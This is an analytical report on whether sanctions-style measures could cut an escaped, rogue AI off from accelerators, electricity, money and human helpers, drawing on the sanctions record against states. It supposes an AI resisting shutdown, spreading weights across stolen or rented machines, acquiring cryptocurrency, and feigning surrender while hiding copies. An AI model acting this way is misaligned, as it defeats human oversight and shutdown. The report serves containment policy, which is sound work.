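# How a rogue AI differs from a sanctioned state

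## What a rogue AI is and what sanctions do

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade and finance that a government, or a group of governments, places on a foreign country, company or person. North Korea, Iran and Russia are under some of the heaviest sanctions, and all three still obtain technology that the sanctions forbid them. People now use that record to predict whether a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that has escaped its developers and that people want to shut down, could be cut off from chips, electricity and money. Sanctioned states are a natural comparison because governments have spent decades trying to cut them off and researchers have studied the results, but it is much less clear how far the comparison holds.

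The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, defines loss of control as a case where general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the same wording.

The "extremely costly or impossible" part of that definition assumes too much for this report, because whether people could regain control of an AI depends largely on whether they could cut off its supplies. Here, a rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and that people are trying to stop, however easy or hard that may be.

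*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the term more broadly, to any system that pursues goals against human interests, including a misbehaving chatbot that its owner could switch off in a minute. The narrower definition also excludes some cases that people do call loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence ministry's logistics system that drifts away from what commanders intend while its justifications keep satisfying the people who oversee it. That could be very dangerous, but the ministry itself supplies the machines and the electricity, and nobody is trying to withhold them.

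METR, a research group that tests advanced models, concluded in its *June 2026 progress report* that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

### What a rogue AI needs

A trained model is a file of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. To run and affect anything beyond the building it is in, a copy of a large model needs five inputs: accelerators, electricity, a network connection, money and willing people. Accelerators are chips, such as data-centre GPUs, built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Renting machines and paying for power takes money, and it also takes people who are willing to deal with the AI, whether or not they know what they are dealing with.

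Published lists overlap with this one but don't match it. Gruetzemacher names five "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, power generation and distribution, production facilities, and autonomous robots. The list omits money and people, probably because it is meant for emergency planning and covers things that a response team could physically shut down. Production facilities and robots matter mainly over the long run, because a system may not need replacement hardware to last a month but will need it to last for years. Bollinger and colleagues ask what an escaped system would try to gather, and they include labour and finance. Those two are central to a comparison with sanctions, because sanctions forbid people to sell a chip, finance the sale or serve the buyer, and never act on the chip directly.

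The inputs can also partly substitute for one another. Bollinger and colleagues point out that an agent might pay for access to a commercial provider's model to do its reasoning, and would then need an account more than its own accelerators. They see this as good news for defenders, because a small number of cloud providers handle most reasoning at the frontier and could watch for such use. But defenders lose this advantage if the AI runs its own weights on hardware elsewhere, and Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines.

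### Three kinds of host

Whatever hardware a rogue AI runs on, someone owns or operates it, and this report calls that party the host. The term covers three quite different situations, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

A rogue AI may run on rented or stolen machines scattered among many owners, none of whom knows what the machines are doing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a scenario in which copies spread through scattered data centres, and Gruetzemacher describes a "swarm" of modestly capable agents on cloud servers and consumer devices, which would be hard to eradicate. Renting a machine creates a customer record and a payment, and the owner can end the contract on learning who the customer is. A ban on deals does not cover stolen machines, because theft involves no deal. Stopping theft is a job for security engineers and the police.

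A willing private host knows what it is running. Bengio and colleagues give malice as one possible motive and a belief that humans ought to have less control over AI as another. They also note that people are forming strong emotional attachments to AI systems, and that some may try to free them on ethical grounds. They stress that nobody knows how common such motives are, or whether the people who hold them could do much to act on them. A willing host has a name, a bank account and a home address in some jurisdiction. If the local police will act, they can use a search warrant, and there is little need for sanctions. Sanctions start to matter when the host lives abroad and the local authorities are slow or uninterested.

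A sheltering state is a government that knowingly protects a rogue AI, or its host, on its own territory. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggested in 2023 that rogue AIs might ally with factions, organisations or states and play them off against each other. Gruetzemacher notes that once a system has spread across borders, responding to it requires either international coordination or violating another country's sovereignty.

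The comparison with a sanctioned state fits best when a state shelters the AI, because the target is then a state, with ports, banks, a population, and ministers whom other governments can threaten or bargain with. The AI's place is roughly that of the weapons programme in the sanctions on Iran. The comparison fits worst when the hosts don't know they are hosting the AI. There is then no border for customs officers to watch and no government to receive a demand, and the companies supplying the AI may be respectable firms in the countries trying to stop it. A willing private host falls in between, and is more like a criminal group than a country.

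One AI could pass through all of these. It might start on stolen machines, find a sympathiser with a server room, and end up under a government's protection. Evidence about sanctioned states could therefore be nearly irrelevant to it at first and quite informative later.

### Sanctions for a newcomer

The party that imposes sanctions is the sender, and the party they are aimed at is the target. Four instruments come up again and again:

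- A trade ban forbids buying or selling some class of goods with the target. The European Union and the United Nations have both imposed arms embargoes on Eritrea and Sudan, an example that Early and Cilizoglu (2020), in *Economic Sanctions in Flux*, give.
- An export control makes a seller get its own government's permission before certain goods or technology go abroad. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued an export control directive to the AI developer Anthropic, ostensibly over the cyber security risks of making a powerful model generally available. The episode is one of two that open *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article about countries that host no frontier AI developer.
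- An asset freeze stops the target from using property within the sender's reach. The US Magnitsky sanctions, which take their name from a Russian tax lawyer who exposed official corruption and died in prison, allow the government to freeze the assets of foreigners it holds responsible for human rights abuses or serious corruption. As Sabatini and Isard (2025), in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, explain, the effects can extend to companies that the person owns or controls.
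- Designation is the legal act of putting a named person, body or property on a sanctions list. A freeze usually follows from it. Russia's financial sanctions of November 2018, for instance, hit more than 322 members of the Ukrainian elite and 68 businesses.

To designate a target, officials have to name it, which is fairly easy when a state shelters the AI or a private host knowingly runs it. If the hosts don't know they are running the AI, officials might be able to name an account or a front company, but that listing loses its value once the AI stops using the account or company.

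Most sanctions also come from a single country or bloc rather than the United Nations. Sabatini and Isard count 596 commercial, military and financial sanctions in force at the end of 2023, excluding Magnitsky sanctions. The United States led on 47 per cent of them and the United Nations on only 6 per cent. Firms outside the sanctioning country or bloc have no duty under UN rules to observe its sanctions, though the United States also uses secondary sanctions, which penalise outsiders for dealing with its targets.

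Sanctions do not always target states. Early and Cilizoglu report that senders now use targeted sanctions on individuals and organisations more often than comprehensive sanctions on whole countries, and that they restrict financial transactions more than they used to. But most of what scholars know comes from twentieth-century cases. This is a problem for anyone reasoning about rogue AI, because the best-studied cases resemble it least.

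Sanctions can be meant to coerce the target, which means making it change its behaviour, or to constrain it, which means denying it goods or money whether or not it changes its mind. Those who impose sanctions often want both. The packages against Iran and North Korea, as Early and Cilizoglu describe them, aimed to weaken the two economies and to force a change of nuclear policy. If the target never gives way, coercion has failed, but constraint may still have worked if the target built less than it otherwise would have.

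Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that a rogue AI would have different motivations from human adversaries and might be impossible to deter or threaten. Gruetzemacher is more hopeful, and expects that credible containment plans would deter some systems by making a takeover riskier to attempt. Neither view rests on observed cases. If the Los Alamos view is right, sanctions could work only by constraining a rogue AI, and we could learn little about their effect on it from historical success rates that count policy concessions.

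### Two opposite inferences

The record of sanctioned states supports two arguments that point in opposite directions.

According to the smuggling argument, a rogue AI would get banned chips because it would be harder to see than North Korea, Iran or Russia. Everyone knows where these countries are and intelligence agencies watch them, but banned chips still reach them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* comes close to this when it suggests that an unleashed AI could use the methods of rogue states, and cites the billions that North Korea has taken through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* made the same comparison two years earlier. Both passages are about getting money, but the argument also has to show that the money can be turned into chips. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) addresses this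 by arguing that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that acquiring it is practically the same as acquiring resources. This step seems to me the most in need of evidence, since the purpose of financial sanctions is to stop those who have money from spending it.

The starvation argument draws the opposite conclusion from the same countries. A sanctioned state has a customs service, banks, diplomats and usually a friendly government or two, yet it still pays a price premium, the extra share that a cut-off buyer pays above the ordinary market price. An AI without a country has none of those advantages, so the argument concludes that determined governments could starve it. *Superintelligence Strategy* again makes the closest published argument, this time in its proposals. It argues that great powers have long denied fissile material and chemical and biological weapons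 to terrorists, and could similarly keep AI chips from rogue actors. However, the rogue actors in that passage are people, and ordinary firms buy AI chips in bulk, which they do not do with fissile material.

Both arguments rest on the assumption that a sanctioned state and a rogue AI differ only in how well placed they are to get round a ban. The AI is better placed in the smuggling argument and worse placed in the starvation argument. Both also blur the difference between getting anything through and getting enough through. Gruetzemacher holds that an advanced AI would need all five survival dependencies to function at global scale, but only some of them to survive locally. A supply of accelerators too small for a national weapons programme might keep one AI running.

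Which argument is nearer the truth depends on six differences between a state and a rogue AI, and several of them cut both ways.

A state can put a data centre on its own territory, where foreign police cannot walk in. But customs officers also know where that territory is, so they know which shipments to stop. An AI on scattered machines has no territory to protect it, and no fixed destination that customs officers can use to identify its shipments.

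The second difference is that a rogue AI has no population to suffer. Sanctions on a country hurt the people who live there, and Sabatini and Isard list that harm among the main worries about their use. Stopping a rogue AI could still hurt people in the countries that try. Gruetzemacher expects that an emergency shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Governments trying to stop a rogue AI might therefore hesitate for the sake of their own citizens.

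Sanctioned states also have patrons, governments that supply or shield them for their own political reasons. Sabatini and Isard describe secret trade among Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, often with China's complicity and support. A rogue AI has no such patron unless a government decides to support it.

A rogue AI could also relocate quickly, because model weights can cross the world over a network, while a country cannot move and a factory moves slowly. Bollinger and colleagues contrast human campaigns that unfold over weeks or months with an AI that could acquire resources in hours. That figure is a conjecture about future systems, and suitable machines might not be available at the destination.

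A state that wants accelerators in its own territory has to get them across a border, whereas an AI can rent computing without shipping anything. Online dealings still leave traces, which Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for in billing anomalies, network traffic and the public records of cryptocurrency transactions.

The last difference is that a rogue AI would want the same chips and rented machines as thousands of ordinary firms, which makes its purchases hard to pick out. It would also have to compete with those firms, and according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, AI development has already created material shortages of GPUs and memory chips.

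## Theories of how sanctions work, and which steps need a population

A rogue AI's lack of a population matters most for coercion, because the usual theory of coercion depends on a population. In that theory, sanctions deprive people in the target country of money, jobs or goods. Those people press their rulers, who give way if the loss outweighs the value of the disputed policy and they believe the sender will then lift the sanctions. A rogue AI has no public to suffer or protest, and if the demand is that it let people switch it off, lifting the sanctions would be of little use to it.

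### From loss to concession

Doubts about this chain go back at least to the sanctions on Rhodesia, where Ian Smith's white minority government declared independence from Britain in November 1965. Galtung (1967), in *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions*, drew on his own observations and informal interviews from about two months later. He objected to what he called "naïve theories of economic warfare" (quoted in Jentleson (2000), *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*). These theories assume that hardship splits a country politically. Galtung thought it might pull the country together first and split it only much later, if ever.

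Shops in the Rhodesian capital put up posters of determined-looking people in uniform tightening their belts, and newspapers printed a photograph of Smith riding a bicycle. The white opposition was largely made up of bankers, industrialists, lawyers, teachers and the press. Galtung thought it had lost prestige to the farmers, who would keep everyone fed during the crisis. Even if the government's opponents had been a majority, they would have had trouble finding out, because they had no adequate way to express their views.

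Interviews from the first weeks of a crisis could not show how it would end. Smith's government held out for 14 years, and Jentleson thinks sanctions, together with a guerrilla war, eventually helped to bring it down. Schneider, a political scientist who compared sanctions from 1949 to 2023, suggests that Galtung's pessimism may partly reflect how seldom sanctions succeeded during the Cold War. But the pattern recurred in Yugoslavia, where Galtung (2006), in *Economic sanctions*, reported that the democratic opposition agreed with the government that the sanctions were unjust, though the two were very much at odds over violence.

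Whether hardship reaches the rulers depends on what Jentleson calls "transmission belts", groups independent enough to turn economic loss into political pressure. South Africa under apartheid had such groups. Sanctions weakened business confidence, sporting bans hurt white South Africans' pride, and the elite went from defending the government to pressing it for a negotiated end to white rule. In Panama, by contrast, General Noriega shielded himself and his associates while the rest of the economy collapsed.

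As Drezner (2011) describes them in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart*, targeted sanctions are meant to hurt a government's powerful supporters and spare the public, so that the supporters press for concessions. He sees a weakness in relying on this pressure alone. Broader sanctions can also work through mass unrest or a change of regime, but targeted sanctions have no other way to work if the government keeps its supporters happy.

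All of these routes depend on people who can make trouble for a ruler. The closest thing a rogue AI has to an elite is its hosts and paid helpers. Unlike South African businessmen, who had to persuade their government, they don't need to change the AI's mind, because a frightened host can cut the power.

### Weighing the loss

Most formal models leave the public out and treat each government as a single rational actor. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) examines one such model from 1999. The sender threatens sanctions, and the target gives way or holds out. If it holds out, the sender either backs down or imposes the sanctions, and the target then gets a last chance to comply. The basic condition for conceding is that the target expects to lose more by holding out than by giving the sender what it demands.

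To bring the public back in, let *L* be the loss that the country still faces if it holds out, and *s* the share of that loss that its rulers feel. Let *r* be the probability, as the rulers see it, that conceding would end the loss, and *V* the value they place on what they would give up. They concede when

*s* × *r* × *L* > *V*.

Suppose a sender asks a state to hand over two suspects. Keeping them is worth as much to the rulers as $4 billion, because it protects their prestige and the loyalty of their security services. The figures in this example are invented.

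| Situation | Loss still ahead | Share the rulers feel | Chance of relief | What conceding saves the rulers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions bite and the promise is credible | $40 billion | 25% | 80% | $8 billion | Concede |
| The rulers doubt the promise | $40 billion | 25% | 30% | $3 billion | Hold out |
| The rulers shift the loss onto their opponents | $40 billion | 5% | 80% | $1.6 billion | Hold out |
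| Firms have already adapted | $12 billion | 25% | 80% | $2.4 billion | Hold out |

Libya in the 1990s looks most like the top row. In *How and when do sanctions work?*, Biersteker and van Bergeijk count the surrender of suspects among the narrow demands that targets are more likely to meet. They say that a promise to suspend the sanctions led to the breakthrough with Libya.

Morgan and Kobayashi suspect that the bottom row is common. Firms find other suppliers and customers or close down instead of waiting for sanctions to end, so most of the cost may come early and be unrecoverable whatever the government does later. A target that would have yielded to the threat of sanctions may then have no reason to yield once they are imposed.

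Now suppose governments ask a rogue AI to let them switch it off for good. It could achieve 100 units of its goal if left alone and 40 under sanctions. Complying would leave it with nothing, so it holds out. Harsher sanctions can't make complying the better choice, because at worst they also leave it with nothing. Offering to lift the sanctions afterwards gives it no reason to comply either, since it would no longer be running.

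This result assumes that the AI cares only about what it can achieve by running and that the senders can threaten nothing worse than shutdown. It also shows that the missing public is not the main obstacle. With no population between the sanctions and the decision, an AI would bear its whole loss itself, so *s* would be 100 per cent, which is better for the sender than any row of the table. A single AI may fit the models' assumption of a unitary actor better than a government does, although many copies on scattered machines might not. Coercion fails in this example at the later steps, where the target compares the loss with the demand and anticipates relief.

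The bargaining model has a poor record even for states. Morgan and Kobayashi tested several of its less obvious predictions on sanctions threatened or imposed between 1945 and 2005. One was that threats succeed more often when carrying them out would cost the sender little. Another was that senders are less likely to impose sanctions that would hurt the target badly, because a target that defies such a threat probably won't give in. They found essentially no support for the predictions, although earlier studies had confirmed others, such as the importance of threats.

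Their explanation is that governments cut economic ties indirectly, by passing laws that require firms to do so, and that the results depend on enforcement and on how the firms adjust. The same would be true of a rogue AI, since a government trying to cut it off would be writing rules for chip sellers, cloud companies and banks. How quickly the AI could replace a lost supplier might matter more than anything the two sides said to each other.

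### What the sender is spared, and what it is not

The sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s show how much trouble a population's suffering can cause the sender. The economy shrank by about half, and the price of a month's food for a family rose 250-fold in five years. Drezner cites a 1999 estimate of 100,000 to 227,000 excess deaths among young children from August 1991 to March 1998. Asked on television about a figure of half a million dead children, the American ambassador to the UN replied that "the price is worth it". Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and much of the world blamed the United States and the United Nations for the suffering.

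Humanitarian exemptions also caused problems. The UN's Oil for Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for essentials, ended in a corruption scandal. The experience with Iraq helped move governments from comprehensive embargoes towards targeted sanctions.

A government that cut off an AI running on its own separate machines would face little of this. Families would not go hungry because the AI had lost its accelerators, so the government would have no reason to exempt food or medicine. The AI would also have no public to rally round it, as Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that Russians rallied round their government under sanctions. Some people might take the AI's side because of the emotional attachments to AI systems that Bengio and colleagues describe, but they would be scattered and would lack a nation's shared belief that it is under attack.

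Drezner notes that governments can keep targeted sanctions going indefinitely because the sanctions interrupt little trade and attract only muted criticism. A sender that harms nobody by withholding chips from a rogue AI would have no humanitarian reason to stop, which favours the starvation argument.

The advantage can disappear when the AI runs in a commercial data centre, which serves many customers, or uses a network that carries everyone's traffic. The operator can turn off only the AI's machines if it can tell which ones they are. Otherwise, the choice may be between leaving the AI running and cutting off innocent customers, possibly including hospitals and banks. The sender would then need exemptions again, and each exemption would leave machines running that might hold a copy of the AI.

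The harm would also fall on different people. Afronomicslaw's *Introduction to Symposium on Economic Sanctions from Havana to Baghdad* (2026) observes that the costs of sanctions do not appear explicitly in the sanctioning government's budget. In Iraq, the harm fell mostly on people who could not vote in the United States or Britain. The users of a shared data centre may well be the sanctioning government's own voters and companies, and they would complain within hours. I therefore expect governments would tolerate much less of this harm than they did in Iraq, even if the danger from the AI were greater.

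### Threats, offers and trust

An AI with goals might still respond to incentives if the sender asks for less or offers more. Generous and colleagues disagree with Gruetzemacher about whether threats could influence such a system, and the example above suggests that the answer depends heavily on the demand. The AI would have nothing to gain from permanent shutdown, but it might agree to stop one activity or to move to a machine that people can monitor.

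Some AI safety researchers have proposed rewarding misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with what their developers intended, for revealing themselves or cooperating. The reward might be a promise to store the AI's weights and run it again later, or money spent on something it values. These proposals mostly concern systems still under their developers' control, but the same reasoning applies to one that has escaped.

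The AI in the earlier example expects 40 units from holding out. Suppose governments offer it something worth 60 units in exchange for shutting down. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will keep their word, the offer is worth 48 units and it should accept. At 50 per cent, the offer is worth only 30 units and it should refuse. But if tighter restrictions cut the value of holding out to 20 units, it should accept the offer worth 30. Withholding supplies can therefore make a deal more likely even if nobody intends the restrictions as a threat.

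One obvious objection is that neither side could trust the other. Once the AI is off, it can't complain or retaliate if people break the promise, and it has no court to appeal to. A later government might see no reason to honour a bargain with a machine that had tried to escape human control. The AI, in turn, could surrender every machine that investigators know about and keep a copy of its weights elsewhere, and a promise from one copy might not bind the others.

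States that distrust each other partly reduce this problem by trading concessions in stages, with inspections in between, but staging helps less when the last concession is irreversible. Reputation might also help a little. Biersteker and van Bergeijk point out that senders and targets both think about how their conduct will look in future disputes, and governments that expected to face more rogue AIs would have a reason to keep their word to the first. The AI would have to believe that governments reason this way, and it might have very little evidence that they do. A deal seems possible to me, but I wouldn't depend on one.

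### Why constraint fits better

Constraint does not require this trust. Denying an AI chips limits what it can do, whether or not it fears the sender, believes the sender's promises or minds being switched off. Biersteker and van Bergeijk recommend constraint for targets that are fighting for survival and for groups such as al-Qaeda that strongly resist coercion. A rogue AI facing permanent shutdown would resemble both. UN targeted sanctions have also succeeded more often at constraining targets than at coercing them.

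The sanctions on Iraq looked like a failure as coercion, because Saddam Hussein obstructed the weapons inspectors for years, but Drezner judges that they were quite effective at denying him weapons of mass destruction. A government could likewise count its efforts against a rogue AI as a success if the system stayed too small to do much damage, even if it never surrendered.

Constraint does little at first against a target that already has enough of the goods being withheld. Arms embargoes in civil wars tend to favour whichever side already has the most weapons, as Drezner notes, because they stop new deliveries but leave existing stocks alone. Similarly, a ban on selling accelerators to a rogue AI would do little in the short run if the AI already controlled enough of them, so investigators would have to find and disconnect those machines.

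Coercion would still matter in a few cases. An AI that had not yet escaped might be deterred, since resisting would still be risky and obeying would not necessarily lead to its destruction. One that had escaped might accept a limited demand or a believable offer. A government that protected an AI would have all the vulnerabilities of an ordinary sanctions target.

Coercion would probably most often target private hosts and suppliers, who have property, families and reputations to lose. Many would give way to the threat of prosecution or an asset freeze. A committed host might not, but sanctions could still isolate them. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that some people whom the UN Security Council listed for financing terrorism felt no shame, because they thought their cause was just, but their neighbours shunned them anyway. A host shunned in this way would struggle to buy electricity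 or rent a building.

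## Statistical studies of past sanctions

Since the 1980s, researchers have estimated that sanctions work in anywhere from about 4 per cent of cases to 40 per cent or more, in large part because they disagree about what counts as a success. Nearly all the cases involve governments trying to change the behaviour of other governments, usually by putting pressure on a population, which a rogue AI lacks. A forecast for a rogue AI would have to rely on the small part of the data that deals with withholding goods and money.

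### Forty successes or five

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott assembled the first large collection of cases for *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which they published in 1985 and updated in 1990. The 1990 edition covers 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and reports 40 successes, or 34 per cent. (Forty out of 115 is closer to 35 per cent. The published figure is 41 out of 120, because the authors counted five cases twice.)

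They gave each case two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the marks and called any product of 9 or more a success, so a case needs at least a 3 on both. If a sender got everything it wanted (4) but sanctions made only a minor contribution (2), the case scores 8 and counts as a failure. The results differ by goal:

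| Sender's goal | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 17 | 34 | 33% |
| Destabilising the target government | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 6 | 12 | 33% |
| Impairing military potential | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Other major policy change | 5 | 15 | 25% |

Impairing military potential is the sanctions goal most like constraint, and it has the lowest success rate. The two successes are the campaigns against Germany in the First World War and against Germany and Japan in the Second. The targets were also defeated militarily in both wars, so these cases are weak evidence of what withholding goods can do by itself.

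Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. He credits sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions, and had no more credible reason for conceding. He attributes 18 of the 40 outcomes to force: six military defeats, seven threats of superior force, and five coups or assassinations with foreign sponsors. In eight more cases, the target made no meaningful concession. Another six were trade disputes, and the evidence on the remaining three was too unclear to judge.

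Some of the original verdicts look hard to defend. Hufbauer and his co-authors credited sanctions with India's success against Hyderabad in 1948, although the Indian army conquered the territory in four days. They also counted the League of Nations' action against Greece in 1925 as a success for sanctions, even though the League's Council had rejected economic sanctions in favour of a naval demonstration. Rhodesia is a less clear case. Pape credits the guerrilla war alone, but Jentleson lists Rhodesia among the major cases that some studies call a success and others a failure.

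Pape's recount left five successes in 115 cases, or about 4 per cent. He re-examined only the cases originally counted as successes, so the recount could only lower the rate. Jentleson thinks the opposite error, underrating sanctions, is the bigger problem. Sanctions may have done their part in a case that failed because the rest of the strategy was poor, or they might have worked if the sender had designed them better. He also calls the evidence behind the original scores limited, unsystematic and often selective. Elliott disputed Pape's findings in 1998, but Pape maintained his position in a rejoinder, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

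The cases Pape excludes are more relevant to a rogue AI than those he counts. He defines economic sanctions as attempts to coerce, which excludes economic warfare, meant to weaken an enemy's economy and so its forces, and strategic embargoes, meant to deny an enemy critical goods. Nigeria's blockade of Biafra made it harder for the breakaway region to import weapons or pay for them, and Pape classes it as economic warfare. He judges that the blockade of Germany in the First World War succeeded as economic warfare, because it contributed to Germany's defeat, but failed as a sanction, because it produced no popular pressure on the government. An effort to keep accelerators from a rogue AI would be a strategic embargo in his terms, so his 4 per cent success rate for sanctions is not evidence that it would fail.

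The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, published in 2007, uses 174 cases in its statistical analysis. Adding cases has not changed the overall failure rate much. Biersteker and van Bergeijk put it at about two in three in the same series of data.

### A larger count with a looser test

The Global Sanctions Data Base is now the biggest collection of sanctions cases. In *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) describe its fourth and latest release, which holds 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. They define a case broadly, based on a distinct official document or media reports of sanctions, and caution that more cases do not mean a matching rise in economic effect. For each objective of each case, they record whether the result was total success, partial success, a negotiated settlement or failure, or whether the sanctions are still in place.

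*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) breaks down outcomes by objective. The most common objective is defending human rights, with 455 cases. About 40 per cent of these are still in place, about 40 per cent ended in total or partial success, about 5 per cent ended in a settlement and 15 per cent failed. Roughly two-thirds of the cases that have ended count as successes, about double the rate that Hufbauer and colleagues found for sanctions in general.

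The gap probably arises because the compilers take their verdicts from public documents and official announcements by the governments that imposed the sanctions. A government that wants to drop an old policy has a reason to announce that it worked, and Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues themselves advise caution about declarations that end sanctions after many years. When Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues (2020) introduced the database, they also reported that success had become more common until 1995 and less common afterwards.

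A larger database, by Yalcin and colleagues, is not much more relevant to a rogue AI. It defines the targets of sanctions as states and sorts objectives into eight named categories, such as ending a war or restoring democracy, plus "other". None of the eight is denying goods to the target. The data have no detail on individual products, so nobody could use them to check whether a ban on one component reduced its supply. They also leave out threats, so they miss cases where the target gave in before the sender imposed anything, which may be among the sender's easiest wins.

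### UN sanctions, judged by purpose

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium drew on more than 50 scholars and policy practitioners. Its data include all UN targeted sanctions imposed between 1991 and 2014, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute, which hosted the project. The researchers divided the 23 country regimes into 63 episodes. They assessed separately how effective each episode was at coercing the target, constraining its access to resources, and signalling that it had violated a norm. The same sanctions could therefore fail at one purpose and succeed at another.

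According to Biersteker and van Bergeijk, UN sanctions were effective 10 per cent of the time at coercion and 27 per cent of the time at constraint or signalling. Out of 63 episodes, that is at most about six successes at coercion and 17 at constraint or signalling. The counts may be lower, because the codebook of the Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019) lets researchers mark an item as missing or not applicable. Judging three episodes differently would have moved either rate by about five percentage points.

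Sampling error also makes these rates imprecise. If the 63 episodes were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 19 per cent for coercion, and from 18 to 39 per cent for constraint or signalling. The actual uncertainty is wider because the episodes come from only 23 regimes, and several episodes from one country share a conflict and often the same leaders.

Even the ratio between the two rates needs care. Constraint may really work nearly three times as often as coercion, or the difference may arise partly because constraint is easier to credit with success. Coercion succeeds when a target changes its behaviour, which outsiders can often observe. To judge constraint, researchers have to estimate what the target would have done with the money or weapons it didn't get. Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe constraint as raising the costs of a target's activities, or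 forcing it into costly changes of strategy or supply, which is a less demanding standard than making it give up.

The study is also getting old. According to the institute's page on its *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases*, the quantitative data were completed in 2013 and an update is planned for 2025–26.

### Whether the predictors carry over

An overall success rate could still be useful if researchers knew what raises or lowers it and could look for the same features in a rogue AI. Biersteker and van Bergeijk list several predictors of success, but some may be weaker than they look, even for states. In *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, Drury (1998) re-analysed the Hufbauer data with a different statistical method and found that most of the relationships he tested were not statistically significant.

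Trade is the predictor with the clearest numbers. When trade with the sender is worth more than 10 per cent of the target's GDP, sanctions succeed almost half the time, compared with a third overall. A rogue AI has no GDP, but the same reasoning applies, because a target suffers most when it loses something valuable that it can't replace. The comparable measures for an AI would be the share of its computing and electricity that comes from firms the senders can give orders to, and how quickly it could find other suppliers. That share might be very high for an AI that rents from cloud companies in the sanctioning countries, and close to zero for one that runs in a sheltering state.

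Studies differ on when sanctions are most likely to work. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about 40 per cent of successes in changing behaviour come in the first year, while some 60 per cent of failures last more than three years. They think this is because targets adapt. But Bryan Early, a political scientist who studies why US sanctions fail, finds that a target with no outside help is most likely to give in after four to ten years. These findings may conflict less than they appear to, because the first is a share of all successes, whoever imposed the sanctions, and the second is an estimate of the chance of success in a given year of US sanctions. Senders also seldom give up quickly, so failed sanctions tend to last a long time whether or not targets adapt.

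Neither timetable suits a rogue AI, because both reflect how fast firms and governments adjust. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions* (Djankov and Su, 2024) cites research on Iran and Russia in which the sanctioning countries' exports fell at first and then recovered significantly within two years, partly because experienced companies exported through neighbouring countries. An AI that could move its weights to another provider might adjust in days. If so, governments would have their best chance much earlier than they do against a state, but they can't work out how much earlier from the historical data.

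A state's type of government affects how it responds to sanctions, but a rogue AI on scattered machines has no voters, generals or ruling party. Democracies give in to sanctions more often than autocracies. Among autocracies, monarchies and regimes built around one person are more vulnerable than military or single-party regimes, because they have tended to rely more on money from abroad. These findings could help predict how a state sheltering a rogue AI would respond to pressure.

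Targets with a strong ideological or religious commitment are a closer comparison for a rogue AI. Biersteker and van Bergeijk consider such targets almost impossible to coerce, and an AI facing shutdown could be just as stubborn. However, they base this judgement on human movements and give no success rate. The judgement also concerns only threats, not whether governments could deprive a rogue AI of chips.

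Of the findings on past sanctions, those about the breadth of the coalition probably apply best to a rogue AI. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues conclude from several studies that multilateral sanctions do significantly more economic damage than unilateral ones. Researchers disagree about whether multilateral sanctions also bring more political success. Biersteker and van Bergeijk think they do, while Early agrees with Hufbauer that broad cooperation helps only some of the time. If the aim is to keep an AI short of hardware, the economic effect is what matters, and the evidence for it is stronger.

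Members of a coalition don't all enforce sanctions equally. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries by about 24 per cent relative to its trade with other countries. The effect was largest for the United States and Canada and smallest for Britain and Japan. Within the European Union, Sweden, the Czech Republic and Poland were the strictest, and the effects were among the smallest for Malta, Estonia and Latvia. A country that imports machinery can't easily shift all its purchases to the most lenient seller because of distance and existing business ties. An AI renting computing power online might be able to, if the lenient country had spare machines. The coalition's average effect would then overstate its effectiveness against the AI.

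A rogue AI has no position on most of these scales, so there is no sound way to adjust the 34 per cent or 10 per cent rate to fit it. Quoting either rate unadjusted as a forecast would mean assuming that a rogue AI is a typical sanctioned state.

### Helpers who want money

A sanctions buster is a third country whose trade or aid makes up for what sanctions take away. The starvation argument depends heavily on the assumption that a rogue AI would have no such helper because it has no political patron. Early finds in *Busted Sanctions* that most of the trade that undermines sanctions is done for profit, which is a good reason to doubt this assumption.

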